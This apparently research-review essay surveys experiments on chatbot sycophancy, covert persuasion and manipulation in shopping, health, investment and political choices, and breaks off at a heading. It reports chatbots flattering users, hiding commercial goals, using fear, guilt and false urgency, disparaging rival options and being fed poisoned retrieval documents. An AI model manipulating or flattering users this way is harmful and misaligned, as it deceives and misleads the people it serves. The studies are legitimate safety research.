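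Disclosure is a choice, so these results show more than likability ratings do. Telling a computer a secret can make later persuasion easier, even if the person doesn't necessarily believe what the computer says. If the bank's customer tells the chatbot that she is afraid of ending up poor like her mother, the chatbot can mention that fear when it recommends the fund.

The order of requests also matters. In the foot-in-the-door technique, a small request comes before a larger one, and people who agree to the first tend to agree to the second because they want to be consistent. The fundraising chatbot that asks for £50 and then £10 uses the opposite order and relies on people returning a concession. Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2021), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, tested the foot-in-the-door technique in an online experiment. People were more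 likely to agree to a chatbot's request for feedback about its service if it had asked for something smaller first. Human-like wording also increased agreement. As with the colour task, however, agreeing took only a little time, and people might be much harder to persuade on a question about their savings.

### Why scripted computers are an uncertain guide

People did not treat older computers exactly as they treated humans. In an experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz, reported in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, people held a structured text conversation with a computer program, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those people put more effort into building a relationship than those who knew it was a program. This is compatible with Fogg and Nass's finding on favours, which shows that people apply the norm of reciprocity to computers. Fogg and Nass compared one computer with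 another, so their result does not show that people apply the norm as strongly to computers as to other people.

The effects could be larger or smaller with language models than with those computers. Language models converse far more like people, and they can praise a particular sentence the user wrote, which is harder to dismiss than a stock compliment. But praise from a computer was a novelty in 1997, and someone who has watched a chatbot call every question excellent may now ignore its praise. Returned favours might also depend on whether users think they are dealing with the same helper. In the colour experiment, people helped less after they moved to another machine, and it is unclear whether chatbot users would see a new conversation as a similar change.

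The largest difference is that "Great job" gives no reason to believe anything about investment funds, whereas a language model that flatters someone usually also supplies facts and arguments on that person's side. If the person then changes their mind, either the warmth or the arguments could be responsible.

Live Science's *People Respond to Computer's Flattery* describes an experiment led by Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford University, in which animated heads presented an argument. Some of the heads copied the listener's head movements with a four-second delay. Listeners judged these heads more persuasive and did not notice the copying, so the influence was covert in the sense that Susser and colleagues require. But someone can judge a speaker persuasive without accepting the argument, so this measure does not by itself show that the copying changed listeners' views.

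### A warm health assistant that gives false advice

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, studied how a conversational manner affects trust in false information. In the Penn State experiment, 477 people used a health assistant that gave them misinformation, including, according to Digital Trends, the claim that ginger could work better than chemotherapy against cancer. One version of the assistant made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, as a person would. The other gave instant, impersonal replies. Liao and Sundar tested each version under four conditions: no way to check the answers, a sign that checking was possible, mandatory checking and optional checking.

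People trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weakening of what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, cannot detect emotions and cannot make subjective judgments. The conversational manner made people less likely to rely on this assumption. Warmth invites people to assume that a friendly speaker means well, and here it also seems to have weakened an assumption that would have protected them.

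Digital Trends reports that just seeing the button for checking made almost no difference. People who used it trusted the assistant less and found its information less credible, but only half of those given a choice used it. Those who chose to check may have been more suspicious from the start, though this problem doesn't affect the group that had to check. People were right to trust this assistant less, because it was spreading falsehoods. But a checking button might also make people doubt an assistant that is usually right, so it remains uncertain whether it would help them tell true answers from false ones.

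Ratings of trust and credibility come closer to measuring belief than ratings of liking do, but they don't measure what people would do. A patient who believes that ginger beats chemotherapy may refuse treatment, or she may ask her doctor first. A familiar manner is also not always reassuring. Rowe's *The AI doc will see you, if that's OK with you* describes an earlier study by researchers from Penn State and the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which patients were more likely to find a health chatbot intrusive if it already had their medical history and chatted with them on familiar terms.

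### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Sycophancy can affect a chatbot's verdict as well as its tone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The Decoder reproduces two of these conversations, both about a decision not to invite a sibling. One chatbot endorsed the decision and praised the way the user had communicated. The other called the exclusion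 unjustified and urged the user to consider the sibling's side.

After discussing a real quarrel, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot disapproved. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people had no memories to weigh against the reply. People also trusted the approving chatbot more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher.

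The first two experiments help separate how much people like an adviser from how much it influences them. In one, Cheng and colleagues made replies either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the difference had no detectable effect on people's judgments about the dispute. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote them all. People trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly, but approval shifted their judgments about as much under either label. This suggests that flattery doesn't work mainly by making people like the adviser, because it would then have worked better for the adviser they liked more. A likelier explanation, supported by an exploratory analysis, is that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

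But Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so the one-point difference could have arisen because approval made people more sure of themselves, disapproval made them less sure, or both. They reasonably left out a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as approval. In the real quarrels, some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the approving chatbot gave the better answer. Most of the outcomes were also intentions. The closest to behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person, which contained an apology or an admission of fault in about 75% of cases after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

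### Agreement on public questions

In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss four political topics with chatbots built on four language models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but they saw the challenging one as highly biased.

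Rathje and colleagues attributed the changes in attitude to a one-sided presentation of facts, and people's enjoyment to validation. This partly supports the rival account, that chatbots persuade mainly by informing, because the facts changed attitudes more than the flattery did. The influence still isn't innocent, because the chatbot cherry-picked the facts, and a user who believes it is unbiased has no reason to ask what it omitted. Validation might also matter indirectly, by bringing people back for more one-sided facts.

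Other experiments found less effect on opinions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of the same model and had them discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and social media moderation. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the ordinary version had no such instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version still answered 82% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

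Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The 37% also combines moves towards a more extreme view with moves towards doubt. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 28% with the ordinary one. Confidence fell in 13.9% and 3.6% of discussions respectively, though the evidence for a difference between the four versions was borderline after correcting for the number of tests. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. Its instructions may also have changed its tone, so people could have been reacting to bluntness as much as to disagreement.

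Compliments can also make people suspicious. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed autonomous vehicles with one of four chatbots. Some changed their position to match the user's, and some complimented the user. When a chatbot did both, people became more sceptical of it. Agreement without compliments made them trust it more, but their attitudes to autonomous vehicles hardly changed.

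### Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot

None of these experiments shows whether people who decide with help from an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot end up worse off than people who decide alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 tasks from economics and neighbouring fields, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing a sum with a stranger. Each person did ten tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or neither, and then made their decision.

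Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation, the gap between the average choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Suppose people are deciding how much of £10 to give to a stranger. Without a chatbot, those who lean towards generosity give £5 on average and the others give £1, so the gap is £4. If the averages are £5.50 and £0.50 after a conversation with the chatbot, it has widened the gap to £5 by pushing people further in the direction they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% expected this kind of widening.

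The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and its tone was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. Yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, so sycophancy affected choices. But even that version did not significantly widen the gap compared with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think the replies contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. In the tasks with correct answers, people who used the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, which fits this explanation.

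For tasks without a correct answer, a narrower gap is harder to interpret, because a chatbot that steered everyone towards the same answer would also bring their choices together. People who used the chatbot were more confident that they had chosen well, but people in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues were also more confident after hearing one side of an argument.

The results of Conlon and Schwardmann and of Cheng and colleagues may both be right, because the chatbots had different information to offer. A chatbot can point out risks that an investor had not considered. In a quarrel between siblings, it has only the user's account, so the user may never consider the other sibling's side unless the chatbot raises it.

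The two studies also got different results on what users like, but they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and participants preferred the approving chatbot. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, which compared ordinary with exaggerated approval, participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain's ratings fit both results, since people liked the accuracy-first version least but did not rate either sycophantic version above the ordinary one. People seem to dislike contradiction without wanting more flattery than chatbots already provide. If so, training on users' ratings would tend to preserve the present level of sycophancy without necessarily increasing it.

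An ordinary chatbot can do harm by agreeing with people without giving them new information. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this on 557 people with a puzzle adapted from the psychologist Peter Wason. In the original, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to find the rule behind them. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up" might test 8, 10, 12, learn that these fit, and become more certain. The actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order, which they could discover by trying 3, 5, 9. A chatbot that keeps offering examples that match their guess makes them surer of a wrong answer without saying anything false. In the experiment, a chatbot with its default behaviour inflated confidence and hindered discovery about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

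## Experiments in which a chatbot is told to steer choices

Some researchers have instructed a chatbot to steer people toward a particular choice, usually without telling the participants, and measured how many it swayed. This resembles how a company with something to sell might use a chatbot, whereas a sycophantic chatbot follows whatever the user already favors.

### A hidden goal, with and without a list of tactics

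Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots and to one of two kinds of decision. Some made shopping decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to respond to low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each scenario included a prewritten request from an imaginary user and four options, one that suited the request and three that were harmful. In the shopping scenarios, one harmful option resembled an online scam, with a low price, few or no reviews and sales only by pre-order. Another exceeded the user's budget for features the user had not asked for, and the third looked cheap but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. In the emotional scenarios, the harmful options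 were avoiding the problem, venting without reflection, and self-blame.

All three chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had access to the participant's scores on a short personality test. The neutral one was told to serve the participant's interests. The manipulative one had the hidden goal of making the participant prefer a particular harmful option. Its prompt set this up as a game, with 100 points for reaching the goal, 50 for moving the participant to another harmful option and none if the participant preferred the best option. A "strategy-enhanced" version had the same goal and scoring, plus a list of established psychological tactics such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

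Participants rated all four options on a ten-point scale, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Sabour and colleagues counted a switch to a harmful option as a negative shift. In the financial scenarios, negative shifts occurred in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative chatbot, 59.6% with the strategy-enhanced one and 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral chatbot in the financial scenarios, which would make that gap smaller but still large.

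The neutral chatbot helped people choose, so these gaps don't show how much worse people chose than they would have without a chatbot. In 31.7% of financial cases, people who talked to the neutral chatbot switched to the best option, compared with 5.3% for the manipulative chatbot. Some of the difference between the groups therefore comes from good advice that the manipulative chatbots didn't give. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary person and lost nothing by choosing badly.

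The list of tactics had no detectable effect on how often people switched to a harmful option, and its effects on ratings were mixed. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the strategy-enhanced version raised ratings of the hidden target by 0.68 standard deviations in the financial scenarios, and the plain manipulative version raised them by 0.48. In the emotional scenarios, the strategy-enhanced version raised them by 0.34 and the plain version by 0.56. With only about 40 people in each group, chance could easily produce differences of this size between the two manipulative versions.

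Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics. But even the plain manipulative chatbot was prompted to reason about the participant's beliefs, emotions and personality-related weaknesses before choosing a strategy, and its training on human writing presumably included many examples of charm and pressure. The experiment therefore tested what an explicit set of tactics added to a chatbot that could already manipulate. The chatbot given those tactics tried to make people feel good far more often than it used guilt trips. What Sabour and colleagues call "pleasure induction" appeared in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8% of those about purchases, compared with 5.1% and 2.4% for guilt trips.

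### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues distinguished more clearly between having a hidden goal and using manipulative tactics. Their research at Google DeepMind tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. They compared a chatbot given a covert goal and told to use manipulative cues, a chatbot given the same goal but told not to deceive, and a set of six one-sided cards.

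In the policy studies, participants discussed a question such as whether the US government should stop funding public broadcasters. They could then sign a petition and give part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group that shared their final view. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. Afterwards they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a further $1 on their plan, believing the stake might double or halve. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one stronger or faster and the other gentler, and could ask to see a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

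Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways, depending on where people started. Those who were neutral or already leaned towards the chatbot's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80 out of 100. Those who started on the opposite side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. The table shows the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix, with the odds ratio against the card group in brackets.

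| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
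| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

In policy and finance, both chatbots changed more beliefs than the cards did, but actions changed less than beliefs. The chatbots clearly affected what people did with their money only in finance, where 8 to 10 percentage points more people staked their bonus. But people were staking it on whatever plan they had settled on, so a long conversation may have led more of them to stake it by making them more confident in their plan, whether or not they had accepted the chatbot's advice.

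The two chatbots differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. In each case the version with cues changed more minds. No policy outcome differed significantly, although the version with cues had used them far more often. A second language model, acting as a judge, checked every reply in the policy studies for eight cues:

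- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, which sets the user against another group or blames it unfairly
- doubt about the user's environment, such as the news media or the people around them
- doubt about the user's own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and in 8.8% from the version given only a covert goal. The first version used cues more than three times as often but was not clearly more effective. Based on the published counts, the difference in flipped beliefs could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 percentage points in favour of the covert-goal version to 10 in favour of the version told to use cues. This rules out a large advantage for manipulative cues in policy discussions, but not a modest one.

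Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy studies, because they had validated the judge only on policy conversations. We therefore don't know how many cues the chatbot used in health, where the instruction to use them made the most difference. The covert-goal version may also have been unusually weak in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to the information it had been given. Participants rated that version's knowledge 2.8 out of 5 in health and 4.3 in policy, and they found it more repetitive in health.

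The policy results fit the account in which chatbots persuade mainly by informing, since a chatbot told not to deceive did about as well as one told to manipulate. Alternatively, cues may push some people towards the chatbot's position and repel others, so that the effects cancel out.

The correlations between cues and outcomes are also mixed. Fear and guilt were associated with less change, while othering and doubt about the environment were associated with more. Akbulut and colleagues corrected these correlations after finding a mistake in how they had filtered the data.

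Some of these correlations may be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues tested several cues against four outcomes and called a correlation significant if one that strong would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Testing all eight cues would mean 32 tests, and one or two would be expected to pass even if no cue had any effect. Researchers usually set a stricter threshold when they run many tests, but Akbulut and colleagues chose not to because they were exploring the data for patterns to test later.

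Even if a correlation between a cue and changed beliefs isn't due to chance, the cue may not have caused the change. The chatbot chose when to use each cue, perhaps in response to resistance, and the topic could affect both which cues it used and how much beliefs changed. For example, a chatbot arguing against public funding for broadcasters has an obvious reason to cast doubt on the news media, and people may be easier to persuade on that question than on health insurance. Doubt about the environment would then correlate with changed beliefs even if it had no influence. To find out whether a cue such as a guilt appeal works, researchers would have to randomly assign which participants receive it.

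The cue counts are uncertain. The judge was correct on about 95% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of a set of borderline replies. When experts reviewed a small sample of borderline replies, their agreement with the judge scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably more reliable than either number, since the same judge assessed both versions.

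A covert goal may lead a model to use manipulative cues even when it is not told to. Akbulut and colleagues also generated policy conversations between the chatbot and simulated users. Cues appeared in 1.9% of replies when the chatbot was told only to help the user decide, 22.3% when it had a covert goal, and 64.5% when it was told to use cues. The rates were higher than with real people, so simulated users are a poor guide to the exact frequency.

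### How the cards affect the comparison

The odds ratios depend on how persuasive the cards were as well as on the chatbots. The chatbot with cues strengthened beliefs in 49% of eligible people in finance and 59% in health. The odds ratio for strengthened beliefs was still higher in finance (4.76) than in health (1.04), because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of people's beliefs, while the health cards strengthened 58%. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as most effective in finance and least effective in health, which fits the odds ratios but not the percentages for the chatbot alone.

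The health cards contained enthusiastic or critical reviews, supposedly from a focus group, including one from someone who fell asleep within 15 minutes. The finance cards contained brief arguments from analysts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the reviews more convincing. For flipped beliefs, finance ranked highest even without a comparison to the cards, so the cards do not entirely explain the ranking. But the studies had no group that received neither cards nor a chatbot, so they cannot show how far either moved people in total.

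The differences between countries need similar caution. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India differed significantly from people in the UK or the US. In policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to an action or spend money. These comparisons pooled the chatbot groups with the card group, so they show that people in India responded differently to the tasks as a whole. They do not show whether a chatbot's manipulation affects people in India more or less.

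### Promoting sponsored books

Advertising gives companies a reason to give chatbots covert goals. *Ads that Talk Back*, a 2024 user study of personalised advertisements placed in chatbots' replies, raised the concern that people might not scrutinise such suggestions as they would advertisements on a web page. Two larger experiments have since measured how much a chatbot with a commercial goal can change what people choose.

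Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly marked one in five displayed books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

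When people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one. When a chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly more. When the chatbot was told to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Salvi and colleagues used five models from different companies and found no significant differences between them.

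The two chatbots had the same interface and catalogue, so the instruction to persuade explains the 34-percentage-point gap between them. This comparison is cleaner than one between a chatbot and a set of cards, but it doesn't separate manipulation from honest salesmanship, because an accurate and enthusiastic description of a good book might also have persuaded some people.

The transcripts suggest that the chatbots did more than express enthusiasm for the sponsored books. They described these books in 67 more words on average and related them to the reader's tastes more often. They added caveats and warnings far more often to the other books, and often gave those books only flat, perfunctory descriptions. They rarely fabricated information outright. This behavior is closer to the cherry-picking in the map by El-Sayed and colleagues than to fearmongering or guilt, and counting only the eight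 cues in the DeepMind studies would miss most of it.

Caveats about rival books and flat descriptions of them predicted a sponsored choice better than any technique for praising the sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots influenced readers more by diminishing the alternatives than by promoting the sponsored book. That may be so, but the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book lavishly, so there were almost no conversations without praise for comparison. The models also chose their own tactics in response to each reader, as in the DeepMind studies.

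In a second round of the experiment a few weeks later, Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent as well as to persuade. It used fewer persuasion techniques, and the share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, still well above the share with neutral descriptions. When participants instead received an open warning and saw a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% chose a sponsored book.

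Salvi and colleagues tested whether steered readers valued the book they had chosen by offering them $1 in its place. In each group, between 30% and 39% of people kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the chatbots created genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book priced between $2.99 and $10, so the test may mainly show that few people cared much about their choice.

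Steered readers also had little to lose, because the promoted book was usually a reasonable match for their request. The chatbot's search tool returned the five books that matched best and marked one of them as sponsored. If disparaging the rival books counts as manipulation, it caused process harm but little outcome harm. A company promoting its most profitable product might not choose one that suits the customer.

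### Promoting the worse investment

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice with an objectively worse option. Participants decided how much to pay into an index fund in each period and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged a lower commission on each payment, and the other took a smaller percentage of the final value. If x is the payment, β the commission and α the percentage fee, then

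final value = (x − β) × (1 − α) × growth of the index.

Suppose provider A charges £1 per payment and 3% at the end, while provider B charges £3 and 1%. If the index does not move, a £200 payment becomes £193.03 with A and £195.03 with B. A £50 payment becomes £47.53 with A and £46.53 with B. Growth multiplies both results equally, so B is better for someone who pays in £200, whatever the market does. The right provider therefore does not depend on a person's attitude to risk. Participants also had a reason to choose carefully, since better investment decisions earned them more money, according to a University of Bayreuth press release (2026).

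The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, was told to promote a randomly chosen provider. When it promoted the better provider, the share of people choosing that provider was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people who got no advice. When it promoted the worse one, the share choosing the better provider was 29.3 points lower. The chatbot had about as much influence when people knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their decision.

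This is stronger evidence of harmful steering than the results with books or imaginary purchases, because people had money at stake and the promoted option was worse by any standard. It is also easier to classify as manipulation, because an accurate and complete comparison of the fees could not favour the worse provider. To make a convincing case for that provider, a chatbot had to omit something, mislead people about how the fees worked or get the calculation wrong.

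The chatbot moved people toward the right provider and toward the wrong one by roughly similar amounts, which suggests that many could not tell its good advice from its bad. This complicates the view that chatbots mainly inform people. People may have been responding to arguments about fees, but a convincing argument helped them only when the chatbot was promoting the right provider.

A chatbot can also mislead people if someone tampers with its sources. *The Illusion of Choice* reports an experiment with a system that retrieves documents and bases its answers on them. The researchers planted misleading documents and told the model to present the evidence in a slanted way. In an artificial task with known correct answers, people's accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points. Because the researchers used both methods together, the result does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

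In another part of the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, participants acted as advisers and earned a commission if an investor chose the provider they were promoting. These advisers moved choices toward that provider, whether it was the better or the worse one, but less than the chatbot did. When the worse provider was promoted, the share of people choosing the better one was 13.6 percentage points lower with the chatbot presented as the bank's than with a human adviser. The gap was smaller, but still present, in an exploratory comparison with people who worked as financial advisers.

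It is not clear why the chatbot did better. It exchanged about as many messages as the human advisers, used similar arguments and gave clear recommendations about as often, although its replies were longer. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and its higher ratings for the chatbot accounted for a considerable part of the gap. But the same model had written the chatbot's replies, so the ratings could partly reflect a bias towards text like its own.

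## Experiments on political attitudes and actions

In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, one provider was better than the other, so a chatbot that promoted the worse one was steering people towards a bad choice. Political questions rarely have a right answer of that kind, so researchers measure how far a conversation moves people towards an assigned position, and some also check whether the chatbot's claims were true. Several of these experiments have very large samples, which lets researchers change one feature of a chatbot at a time and see how much of its influence depends on that feature.

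### How far one conversation moves opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a chatbot instructed to win them over to one side. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political positions on subjects such as immigration, housing and taxation. Participants had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten, and on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion 9.4 percentage points towards its side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

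Some participants read a 200-word argument by the same model instead of talking to it. The text by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved it 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the text moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.60 more. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. Either way, a text that takes a minute to read had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

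The extra third might not come from dialogue itself, because seven turns can hold far more text, and more arguments, than 200 words. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation over a single generic message, but a study without a very large sample could easily miss a three-point gain.

Opinions about well-known politicians move less. Before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. The chatbot was told to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the other person's views, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the US experiment took place in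 August and September 2024 with 2,306 people, and that the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One in 21 people changed sides after talking to the Harris chatbot, and one in 35 after talking to the Trump chatbot, according to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*.

In Canada and Poland, about one in ten changed sides. According to Scientific American, the largest shift came from a smaller experiment, with 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. By autumn 2024, Americans had heard a lot about Trump and Harris and probably much less about psychedelics. If chatbots persuade by informing, they should have the most effect on topics people know little about. These results fit that pattern, but the countries and questions also differ in many other ways.

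Lin and colleagues compared their results with published estimates for television advertisements, which came from other people in other settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign videos within one experiment. They tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in two rounds, on two issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants who live in the state. On the immigration question, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. A technical fault turned the minimum wage video into a blank page, so Chen and colleagues adjusted an estimate from an earlier experiment. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

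Exposure was unequal, since the chatbots wrote about 600 words over seven turns. The comparison is fair for choosing which tool a campaign should use with people who will sit through either, but it doesn't show that chatbots persuade more per minute than video. These figures also count people who became supporters, so they are not comparable with a shift of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

### How long the change lasts

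Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of their effect remained after more than a month. Most of the change faded, as the shortcut account of how chatbots persuade predicts, but much of it lasted, as the information account predicts, so these figures don't help to decide between the two. Fading is also compatible with the information account, because people forget facts and may hear the other side within a month.

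*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders and has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The chatbots had moved these participants by 12.9 points at the time, and 1.9 points remained. The human persuaders had moved them by 7.3 points, and the remaining 0.4 was too small to distinguish from zero.

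### Size, training and instructions

The 2025 experiments varied the chatbot in several ways. For each change, the table shows how far chatbots moved opinion without it and how many percentage points it added.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training (projected) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Newer post-training by OpenAI (GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 | 8.6 |
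| A second model picks the most persuasive draft (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive draft (commercial models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 | 8.5 |

Developers make a model larger by giving it more internal parameters and more text to learn from, both of which take more computation. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same conversational training to models from the Qwen and Llama families, which anyone can download and modify. Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points to the models' persuasive effect. Among commercial models, which each company trains in its own way, they found no reliable link between size and persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or xAI's Grok 3, although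 both are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by more than a hundredfold increase in computation was projected to add. The two versions are probably the same size, so the difference presumably comes from their post-training.

The researchers also did their own post-training, but teaching the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. Selecting replies with a second model worked better. They trained this model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the second model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg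 and colleagues infer that people with few resources could build a highly persuasive chatbot. Those people would still need something to score the drafts, though, and the experiment used a version of GPT-4o for this.

Each chatbot received one of eight instructions at random. One was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to use moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of values the listener already holds) or to use deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners listen without judgment and draw out people's own experiences. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. All these techniques come from research on political persuasion, so the ranking is little evidence of how facts compare with guilt trips or false urgency.

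### Counting the claims

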